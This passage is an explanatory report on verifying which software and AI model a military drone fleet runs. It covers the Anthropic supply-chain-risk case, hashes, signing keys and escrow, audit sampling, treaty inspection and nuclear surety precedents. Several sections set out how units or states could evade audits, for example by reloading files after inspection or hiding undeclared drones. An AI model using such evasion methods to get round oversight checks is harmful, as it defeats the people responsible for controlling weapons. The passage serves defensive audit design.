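Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law addresses "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The quotation appears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. In Henderson's view, Congress did not have in mind a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary in *Anthropic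 PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition. This is the opposite of her position and probably a mistake.

The two courts disagree more sharply about the government's motive than about technology. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term, and Henderson did not reach the issue. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny.

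Outside lawyers are divided too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

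Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Leaving the supplier has meanwhile taken the Pentagon months. Its order of early March gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. According to Constantin, its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

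### Which question the hashes answer

A buyer can use a hash to detect changes the supplier has made, but to find out whether the supplier is able to make changes, the buyer has to know who holds the signing keys and which connections reach the system. Neither check reveals what is inside the version the buyer accepted.

| Question | F-35 | Claude Gov | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the software changed since approval? | No public account of partners checking | Undisputed evidence that the weights stay fixed | Hashes and attestation |
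| Can the supplier change or stop it remotely? | Programme office denies it; no public evidence of a switch | Undisputed evidence that it can't | Control of keys and connections |
| Was the delivered version sound? | Partners test it but can't read the source | The Pentagon tests it, but nobody can read the weights | Testing, source review and lineage, none of them conclusive |
| Will support continue? | Depends on American policy | Ended by the Pentagon | Contracts, stocks and a second supplier |

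If the approved F-35 software contained a kill switch, every jet would pass its hash check. The buyer could still use matching hashes to confirm that the supplier had added nothing since approval, which would be useful in a crisis.

The Pentagon could have settled its original complaint about mid-operation changes fairly cheaply with a signed manifest, keys under its own control and servers without a connection to Anthropic. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the district court found nothing in the record showing which ones the Pentagon had considered. The appeals majority accepted that breaking with Anthropic entirely avoided the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude. The technical measures would not have resolved the dispute over permitted uses, which was always a matter of contract.

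### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer with the source code can look for a hidden command, but it also has to know that this code produced the program it runs. Britain had this problem with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. A dedicated centre, funded by Huawei and overseen by British officials, examined the company's source code for years. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the board could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not trace the code to the programs running in British networks. For a neural network, the source is the training code and data, and a buyer who reads them still can't explain the weights.

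Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its source code, build tools and weights with a third party, who releases them to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. This protects the buyer against abandonment but not tampering. Deposits also go out of date. If the drones run version 12 and the deposit holds version 9, the buyer will recover software that no drone uses. Engineers can check a deposit by rebuilding the software from it once a year, under supervision, and comparing the hash with the manifest. The third party should be outside the supplier's country if possible, because an export ban could otherwise block the handover when the buyer needs it, but the supplier's government may refuse to allow that.

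**Local rebuilding** connects the source code to the running program, which the British centre could not do. It also gives the buyer's engineers practice in building the software, and an escrow deposit is of little use without that practice. Rebuilding is realistic for the drone's vision model if the seller hands over the data, but not for a model of Claude's size.

Signing keys held by the buyer are the best protection against remote changes by the seller. The drones would require two signatures on every release, one from the seller and one from the buyer. The seller then couldn't change the software alone, and the buyer couldn't load untested software and blame the seller for the result. But if the seller stopped supporting the drones, the buyer couldn't sign a release alone either. The contract should therefore let the buyer's root key replace the seller's key under stated conditions,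 such as 90 days without support. The scheme also works only if the seller, who built the hardware, left no other way to change the software. A buyer can test whether the drone refuses software signed only by the seller, but that test won't find a concealed key.

**Data rights** determine what the buyer may lawfully do with the files. American procurement rules generally give the government broad rights in software that it paid to develop and narrower ones where the company paid. These rights do not guarantee that the buyer receives the files, so the contract must also list what the supplier has to deliver. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the F-35 programme's early failure to secure data rights had created a lasting monopoly. GAO has repeatedly reported that the Pentagon lacks technical data it needs to maintain the jet.

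An ally buying the 400 drones should ask for the signing key first, because the seller gives up little by providing it and reveals no secrets. The right to retrain the vision model is probably worth more than the full source code, since the model goes out of date fastest. Israel's arrangement suggests that the buyer can limit its demand by having the seller define a stable interface between the flight software and the recognition module, so that the buyer can replace the module without changing the rest.

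### Why suppliers refuse

Source code and weights are often a supplier's most valuable property, and each extra copy gives a competitor or an enemy another chance to steal them. A thief could study the F-35's code for weaknesses that would affect every air force that flies the jet, including the American one. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because whoever has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

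Suppliers also worry about blame. If a buyer alters the decision program and a drone attacks an ambulance, theaker will have to show that its own version would not have done so. Signed manifests help because they record who approved the version on board. Separate versions for 15 customers would also mean 15 sets of tests after each fix. Some of the reluctance is commercial, since a buyer that can't maintain its own software has to keep paying somebody who can.

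Anthropic, by contrast, had already handed over models that it could no longer reach, and it refused permission for two uses. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A buyer can reasonably answer that it has its own testers and bears the legal responsibility. But a supplier that limits a use because it knows of a weakness also gives the buyer evidence about whether the model is fit for that use, which a hash or signing key would not provide.

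Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA expects the ruling to create uncertainty for technology companies that want defence work. If companies respond by not disclosing their models' limits, buyers will have less information to judge whether a delivered version is sound.

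## Inspecting a fleet and handling mismatches

The people who fly, maintain or supply the drones carry out most of the checks described so far, so a unit that has knowingly loaded its own retrained model can leave that model out of its reports. An outside auditor has to check the drones without relying on anything the unit provides.

### An audit that does not rely on the unit

The auditor starts with the serial number of every drone, taken from purchase and loss records instead of the unit's own list. The auditor arrives unannounced and draws serial numbers at random, and no drone leaves the site until the check is over. If reloading the approved files takes ten minutes, one technician can restore eight altered drones in 80 minutes, so even a few hours' notice could make the audit worthless. Drones away on a mission or in repair stay on the auditor's list for a later visit, because otherwise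 the unit could avoid the check by sending altered drones away.

The auditor also brings a reader that the unit has never handled. The reader can check a drone by remote attestation, or copy the drone's storage and hash the copy. Copying works even on older drones without a root of trust, but it would miss a second memory chip that the reader can't reach. The auditor should therefore open a few drones and look for extra chips.

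The manifest has to come from the approving authority's archive, because the unit could offer a genuinely signed one for a withdrawn version.

A matching hash shows only what the drone was running on the day of the audit. To learn what it ran last month, the auditor compares the mission logs with records that the unit doesn't control, such as a sealed counter of motor hours. If the motors have run for 62 hours and the logs cover 55, someone must explain the seven hours missing from the logs.

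### How many drones to check

Suppose somebody has altered 8 of the 400 drones. The first drone the auditor draws has a 392 in 400 chance of being clean. If it is, the second has a 391 in 399 chance, and so on. The chance that 59 drones are all clean is:

392/400 × 391/399 × … × 334/342 = about 28 percent

The auditor therefore has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. Auditors often check 59 items because, in a very large population, that gives a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one item in 20, though rarer faults need larger samples.

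| Altered drones, out of 400 | Chance that checking 59 finds at least one | Drones to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 55 |
| 8 | 72% | 124 |
| 2 | 27% | 311 |
| 1 | 15% | 380 |

A clean sample of 124 means that if eight or more drones were altered, the auditor had at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. It doesn't make it 95 percent certain that the whole fleet is clean. The figures assume that the reader detects every altered drone it examines. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the chance of finding at least one of the eight falls from 95 to about 90 percent.

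When altered drones are concentrated in one unit, sampling the whole fleet is more likely to find them than checking a single unit thoroughly, although it requires more travel. Suppose the fleet consists of ten units of 40 drones and all eight altered drones are in the same unit. An auditor who checks every drone in one randomly chosen unit has a 10 percent chance of finding them. Checking 40 drones drawn at random from the whole fleet gives a 57 percent chance of finding at least one.

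The authority has to check every drone when even one altered drone is unacceptable, as with drones that select their own targets. It also has to check them all after confirming deliberate tampering, or when somebody may have compromised a signing key or depot computer, because it then needs to find every affected drone. Checking all 400 drones by attestation over a cable, at five minutes each, would take about 33 hours of work. A force can therefore do this routinely and use sampling only for slower checks, such as copying storage and opening cases.

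### What a mismatch can mean

If 1 percent of drones fail the comparison for harmless reasons, an audit of 124 drones has about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch even if nobody has cheated. When a mismatch appears, the auditor's job is to find its cause.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | What to do with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted storage | A few pieces of the file differ; the memory chip reports errors; a second reading may give another hash | Replace the chip and reload |
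| Authorised regional version | The files match another current manifest, which the authority signed for that region | Correct the auditor's records |
| Unrecorded field repair | The files match an older release or a known spare part; part numbers differ from the maintenance record | Restore the approved files and complete the record |
| Tampering | The file works but matches no known version; signature checks are off; log entries are missing | Keep it untouched for investigators |

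If several drones have the same unknown hash, separate storage faults are unlikely to be the cause, because random damage would almost never produce the same file twice. The cause may still be innocent, such as a depot copying one damaged file to all of them.

Before a crew reloads the approved version to resume flying, someone should copy the whole storage and the logs, because reloading destroys the evidence. They should also copy the contents of working memory if possible, since these are lost when the power goes off. Engineers can then compare the copied version directly with the authority's archived files. A saboteur might alter only a few weights to imitate storage damage, but random damage is an unlikely cause if the altered model still recognises trucks and tanks perfectly and has stopped recognising ambulances.

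### Who is told, and what stops flying

The auditor should report a mismatch to the unit's commander and the approving authority the same day. The authority can then warn other units and allied buyers that use the same release or depot. The developer may be able to identify an unfamiliar file, but if its own release process is under suspicion, security investigators should see the evidence first. Military lawyers need to know if the drone has taken part in an attack since its last clean check. If it passed on 1 June and failed on 20 July, they need to review any attacks in those seven weeks. Legislators mainly need totals, including how many mismatches nobody could explain.

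A drone that fails inspection should stay on the ground until somebody finds the cause, unless it turns out to have an authorised regional version. A bad memory chip in one drone doesn't justify grounding the others. The whole unit should stop using the model if the auditor finds a working file that nobody can identify, or a drone with its signature check switched off, since whoever made the change probably had access to the other drones too. If the unapproved file carries valid signatures, the authority should halt all updates and check the entire fleet, because somebody else may have the authority's signing keys.

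Mismatches can also be used to excuse an unlawful attack. A commander can blame a corrupted file, and a government can blame an unauthorised change, much as xAI blamed one for Grok's posts about South Africa. Either explanation may be true. An attestation report made just before launch and stored outside the unit helps investigators decide. If the report lists the approved version, the claim of an unauthorised change is hard to defend. If it lists another version, access records may show who loaded it.

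Officials may also use a match as an excuse, arguing that nobody was at fault because the drone ran approved software, even though the commander used it somewhere the testers never considered.

### The state of American oversight

Audits like these need staff and a complete list of systems, but the Pentagon's overseers have too few staff and an incomplete list. The broadest recent public review is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It covers "responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

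GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. The answers date from the summer of 2025, and GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Someone could also monitor outputs without checking which version produced them.

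A more basic problem is that a random sample drawn from the list of systems can't include any that the list omits. Officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 but told GAO that the true number was probably higher.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible for this policy had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to settle problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but EconoTimes lists both recommendations as still open.

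Independent weapons testing has shrunk as well. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. By January 2026 it had 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its cyber assessment group had fallen from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled.

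The gap is widest among weapons on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track that skips some of the usual buying steps. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid testing that the law requires. GAO identified this as a risk and did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that fast-track policies largely failed to reflect good practices such as repeated rounds of testing, which matter most for software that changes often.

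A unit can still compare hashes, but a match is worth less if the approved version had little independent testing. Outsiders will also find it harder to judge how much a match is worth, because the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of the older reports and oversight lists online.

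### Foreign inspectors

A treaty inspector has a harder job than a national auditor, because the host state may want to cheat. The published proposals focus on human control over the use of force, but some of their methods could also help check which model a weapon runs.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered. Each state would hold its own records and give a treaty organisation only their hashes. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would produce that one record, and inspectors would check it against the hash. At 32 bytes per hash, 50 attacks a day would produce 1.6 kilobytes of hashes daily.

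The hash would prevent a state from rewriting a record after an accusation, but the record might have been false from the start. A state could also omit an attack, although witnesses or wreckage might then reveal an attack with no matching hash. If each record also included the drone's attestation report, inspectors could see which software versions the drone had loaded before a real attack, and not only which ones it held during a visit.

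Mittelsteadt tries to make visits acceptable by limiting what inspectors see. The host opens "verification zones", such as the part of a drone that releases weapons, and keeps the rest closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume may contain AI. Inspectors then trace where the open part gets its commands. If a command to fire can come from a closed zone, they can't rule out that AI gives it. A small program between the zones, called a checkpoint, could let a navigation AI pass on coordinates while blocking any command to fire.

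On the example drone, this might establish that only a person can release a weapon. But inspectors would learn nothing about the vision model in the closed zone, which selects the vehicles marked for the operator and could be replaced every week. Mittelsteadt also expects that many existing weapons would be hard to divide this way, and that opening any part to foreigners would increase the risk of cyberattack.

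A state could also show inspectors one system and field another. Random selection and the inspector's stored hashes help only with drones the state has declared. If it declares 400 and hides 40 more in a warehouse, inspectors will not find those 40 by sampling the 400. If reloading a drone takes ten minutes, ten technicians could also reload all the declared drones within seven hours of the inspectors' departure.

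Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state can cheat and adopts a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Yearly inspections can't meet that standard if the software can be changed in an afternoon. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes a device on the weapon that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result. That might work for drones in storage, but few commanders would accept broadcasts from a drone that needs to avoid detection.

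Another objection is that software gives off no outside signal to measure. As a partial answer, Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could look for AI chips, which are visible on a circuit board. But a small drone may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. Many drones also use AI for navigation, so finding an AI chip wouldn't show that AI selects targets.

The other answer is to measure the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit while running. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns during an inspection and raise an alarm when it detected an unfamiliar one, without reading any code. In DARPA-funded research, this method detected added malware more than 99 percent of the time. Ageing chips can also change the readings, as can power lines and jamming equipment, so the sensor might raise a false alarm whenever the drone moved to a new area.

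The malware result probably doesn't apply to altered weights. Malware makes the processor run new instructions, whereas a retrained model of the same design runs the same instructions on different numbers. Nobody should assume that the sensor would detect the difference until someone has tested it on neural networks.

The objection therefore holds for satellites and other distant sensors. Closer measurement is possible only if the host agrees to a device on or near the weapon and both sides trust that device. Establishing such trust is also a long-standing problem in inspecting nuclear warheads.

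## What nuclear weapons practice offers

For more than sixty years, the United States has worked to ensure that its nuclear weapons always function when the lawful authority orders their use and never function otherwise, an aim it calls surety. The two demands conflict because any lock that can prevent a wrongful explosion can also fail and prevent an ordered one.

The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) lists four surety standards, which require "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate use without orders, and inadvertent use, and to ensure adequate security.

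### Preventing an accidental explosion

Department of Defense criteria limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. For a stockpile of 5,000 weapons, the first limit allows at most a 1 in 200,000 chance that any of them detonates in normal conditions.

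Engineers can't confirm such figures by testing alone. By the same rule that called for 3,000 ambulance pictures, they would need about 3 million simulated accidents without a failure. They rely instead on separate barriers that they can analyse one at a time.

Most of these barriers keep electrical energy away from the detonators. A strong link is a switch that blocks the energy and is built to survive an accident. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to explode and that is built to fail early. In a fire, the weak link should fail first, so the weapon is already inoperable if the strong link fails.

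The strong link opens only when it receives a unique signal, a 24-bit pattern that expresses a person's intent to use the weapon. A random sequence of 24 bits has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching it, and the switch locks up after a single wrong bit. The pattern isn't secret, because it is meant to prevent accidents, not to stop unauthorized people. Other sensors check that the weapon has followed the expected flight path, so a bomb in a burning truck would fail that check.

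Two barriers that each fail in one accident in 1,000 meet the one-in-a-million limit only if they fail independently, like signing keys. NTI's *A Perfect Record* adds that estimates for an event that has never happened rest on little data and subjective judgment, and that it is hard to consider every way a system might fail. The official figures are therefore better read as design limits than as measured risks.

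### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The original worry was that an ally might use an American weapon without permission.

The details of how permissive action links work are secret. Bellovin, who had never held a security clearance, pieced together an account from public sources in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). He suggests that the lock interrupts the high-voltage path to the detonators, perhaps by controlling one of the strong links. On that account, entering the right code removes one barrier, and the crew still has to arm and release the weapon.

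Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones. If the limit were ten tries, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Different groups of weapons have different arming codes, so the authority can unlock one group without the others. Other codes disarm the weapon, test the lock or change its keys. Changing the keys lets the authority replace a leaked code.

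Custody of the codes is separate from custody of the weapons. Bellovin reports that air bases hold PAL codes only in encrypted form, and that the card the president carries is used to authenticate an order and contains no PAL codes. Minuteman III missiles have a similar control. According to the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching them. One officer compared enabling a missile to cocking a gun. The two crew members must then each vote to launch.

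The armed services resisted PALs at first because they resented the distrust and feared that the locks would make weapons unreliable. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, deployment was slow. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no PAL in 1974, and half the PALs in service in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

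### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had defeated the purpose of Kennedy's order by setting the missiles' unlock code to 00000000. When Congress asked, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

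Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. Under a 1973 manual, crews were to keep the code switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, though a 1978 checklist did. Between those years, according to a declassified official history, the Air Force removed the enabling code from the launch centres so that one crew member could sleep on duty. Crews could then unlock missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

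These documents, as Blair quotes them, fit his account much better than they fit the denial. The exact digits matter less than where the code was. Until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles, so the code did nothing to stop them. Computer makers failed in the same way when they left sample keys in finished products. An auditor should therefore confirm that a lock exists and also try the default code.

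Even a well-kept code shows only that someone with authority permitted an attack. It can't replace a hash because it doesn't verify which software will carry out the attack. Suppose each of the 400 drones can't attack until its operator enters a secret code. If somebody replaced one drone's vision model, the code would still unlock that drone, and the attack would go ahead with the wrong model.

### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

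Software certification is a closer precedent. The Department of the Air Force manual applies to software that helps target, arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. It counts settings and data files that affect the weapon's operation as software, so it would presumably cover model weights. Units may use only certified versions, and the programme must prove that the version going into service is identical to the certified one, for example by comparing them bit for bit.

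The most demanding review is a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, which looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. It works roughly like this:

1. The programme office chooses a second organisation that is independent of the developer in its management, money and technical work. The Air Force Safety Center has to approve the choice.
2. This organisation gets its compilers and other tools from their original suppliers where it can, instead of taking the developer's copies.
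3. It writes its own tests and keeps them secret from the developer.
4. It examines the source code, runs the finished program on equipment equivalent to the real weapon's, and looks for anything the program could do without authorisation.
5. It recompiles the source code and compares the result bit for bit with the program the developer delivered.
6. It sends its report to the Safety Center. If it finds signs of sabotage, it reports them there directly.

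The developer may not hire former members of the review team onto the same programme for at least three years. The manual also calls for developers to buy their compilers in ways that hide what the compilers are for, so that a toolmaker can't plant malicious code meant for a nuclear weapon.

The review is hard because it has to prove a negative. According to a company proposal listed by Inknowvation, testers can easily check that a missile launches with the right codes, but reviewers must establish that it cannot launch without them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that nobody can check every combination of states that nuclear software could produce. The manual therefore restricts how developers write the software. For instance, the software may not modify its own instructions or contain unused code, and its source code must be easy for reviewers to read.

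It also sets rules for the weapon in operation. The system must have a root of trust and secure boot, treat a program as not loaded until it receives confirmation, and report the result to the crew. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its code while running, it must return to a safe state. A drone that checks its files only at start-up would not meet this rule.

Such reviews are expensive. The Air Force gave Northrop Grumman a $99.1 million contract for work that includes cross-check analysis of the Minuteman III's software and hardware, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance*. The same sum spread over the example fleet would be about $248,000 per drone.

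People as well as programs can introduce a wrong version. U.S. Air Force rules set up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. The rules cover certified critical components as well as complete weapons, so a technician can't lawfully work on such a part alone. Crews have broken them, however. Blair writes that before the change of 1977, missile crews routinely slept on duty, against the rules. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, ranging from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules.

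### Certifying again after a change

Any change to nuclear critical software, the part that can affect the signals for arming or using the weapon, requires recertification. When a cross-check analysis is necessary, reviewers must examine every component that exchanges data with the changed software, not just the changed lines. Moving the same source code to a new processor or compiling it with different tools also requires a new review. This rule is sensible for neural networks too, because compiling has made some well-behaved models misbehave.

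Changes elsewhere in the weapon usually need only repeated tests. But the Safety Center can order a full review once enough small changes have accumulated, even if the critical software has not changed. A full review triggered the same way would have caught the slow rise in errors over the example fleet's twelve monthly updates.

The manual forbids continuous delivery (frequent, automated releases to users) for nuclear critical software. It permits continuous delivery for other software on the same weapon if designers keep the two separate. The critical software may send data out, but it may not accept data or commands from the frequently updated software.

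Some of these rules may have changed since, because the manual was under revision in June 2025, with publication expected later that year (Air Force Materiel Command, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025).

### The F-35A's certification

The F-35A received its final certification to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb on 12 October 2023. *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb* (Breaking Defense, 2024) cites the programme office as saying that the effort took more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry organisations. The certification covers only the F-35A with the B61-12, at designated units. Other units don't get the equipment and staff for the nuclear mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone*.

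The flight tests included ten guided releases of test bombs, the last in 2021, according to DVIDS's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)*. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) describes the software review, which proceeded separately.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The independent team completes its report on the software |
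| October 2021 | The Safety Center's weapons division challenges the team's independence |
| December 2021 | The F-35 office records an agreed way to settle the matter |
| July 2022 | The Safety Center certifies the design as safe |
| September 2022 | The Air Force certifies the whole design |
| October 2023 | Operational certification, which also covers trained staff and inspected units |

The challenge arose partly because the review team had used the contractor's laboratory, staff and software. The government had no F-35 laboratory of its own because the contractor owned the equipment. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the team had stayed independent and that the Air Force had met its requirements. The weapons division maintained in its comments that the team had not been independent throughout. The Air Force's safety chief agreed that the manual should define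 independence and cover how reviewers may use a contractor's laboratory.

A drone buyer could easily have the same problem, because a second organisation can't examine a model independently if the supplier owns the only equipment that runs it. The buyer should therefore include a test bench in the purchase contract.

The delay would be harder to fix. The safety certificate came 13 months after the software report, although the dispute and other work account for part of that. A fleet updated monthly would have received 13 updates in that time.

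### Measuring a warhead with equipment that nobody trusts

Certification assumes that the people checking the weapon are on the same side as its owner. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead is not on the owner's side. The object's radiation would identify it, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The owner fears that the inspector's detector will record those secrets, and the inspector fears that a detector supplied by the owner will report every object as a real warhead.

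An information barrier addresses the host's fear that an inspection will reveal secret details of a warhead's design. The detector and its computer sit in a sealed box that takes the full measurement, compares it with a stored reference, and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway, which began working together on warhead verification in 2007, jointly built a prototype so that both sides knew how it worked.

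Random selection addresses the inspector's fear that the host has rigged the equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and five others to take apart. If the host has rigged one box, that box has a 10 percent chance of being used for the measurement and a 50 percent chance of being taken apart. Rigging more boxes makes discovery more likely, and with five rigged, the host's chance of cheating unnoticed falls to about 0.4 percent. The inspector has to choose the boxes before the measurement, because the host will not let a box leave once it may hold secret data. These odds assume that taking a box apart reveals the rigging, which is doubtful for a modern chip with billions of transistors.

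In 2019 the researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser addressed that difficulty by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple computers. The chip's designers could not have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections, and its circuits are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

A drone inspector could use the same arrangement, with a box that hashes the drone's files and shows a green light if they match the approved versions. A processor as slow as the 6502 would probably take days to hash a 500 MB model, but with a hash tree it could check a few randomly chosen pieces instead.

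The box would still depend on the drone to supply the files it actually runs. The reference is also easier to falsify than a warhead's. Inspectors can take a warhead's reference from a missile on alert, since a state is unlikely to keep fake warheads on its own missiles. A drone on duty offers less assurance because a technician can quickly reload its files.

### What survives on a cheap drone

Nuclear weapons are few, guarded and seldom changed, whereas drones are numerous and cheap, and military units update them often. These frequent updates are a bigger obstacle than fleet size. A software review costs the same for 400 drones as for 10,000 if they all carry the same files, and even a $99.1 million review would come to about $9,900 per drone for the larger fleet. But if reviewing one version cost $5 million, reviewing twelve versions a year would cost $60 million.

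| Nuclear practice | How a drone force could use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit comparison before release | On every release | A second build, and minutes of computing |
| Review by a second organisation | In full for the software that changes rarely; shorter tests for each new model | Millions of dollars, and months of delay for each full review |
| Two-person handling | For signing, key changes and the depot computer that releases updates | A second qualified person at a few sites |
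| A new review after accumulated changes | At a fixed number of updates or a limit on total errors | Some updates have to wait |
| A code that authorises use | On weapons that units store or that an enemy may capture | Units without the code can't attack |
| Constant guarding | In depots only | Drones at the front stay exposed |

Two-person handling of every drone would be harder to sustain. If each of 400 drones gets one update a month and each update takes ten minutes to load, a second person adds about 67 hours of work a month. The force could instead let one technician load the files, if the drone's hardware checks their signatures and two people control what gets signed.

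The most useful idea to borrow is probably separating critical software from the rest. On the example drone, the start-up checks, signature checks and weapon-release program could form a small core that seldom changes and gets the full review. The vision model could then change every month. This works if the model only marks vehicles on a screen and a person gives the command to attack, because the core then receives no commands from the model.

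On a drone that selects its own targets, the model's output leads directly to the release of a weapon, so the model is part of the critical software. But it can't meet the manual's requirement for source code that reviewers can read. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* would exclude AI from nuclear command and control because nobody can assure it to the required level. A force that fields such drones anyway can copy the nuclear controls on versions, keys and staff, but it has no nuclear precedent for certifying the model itself.
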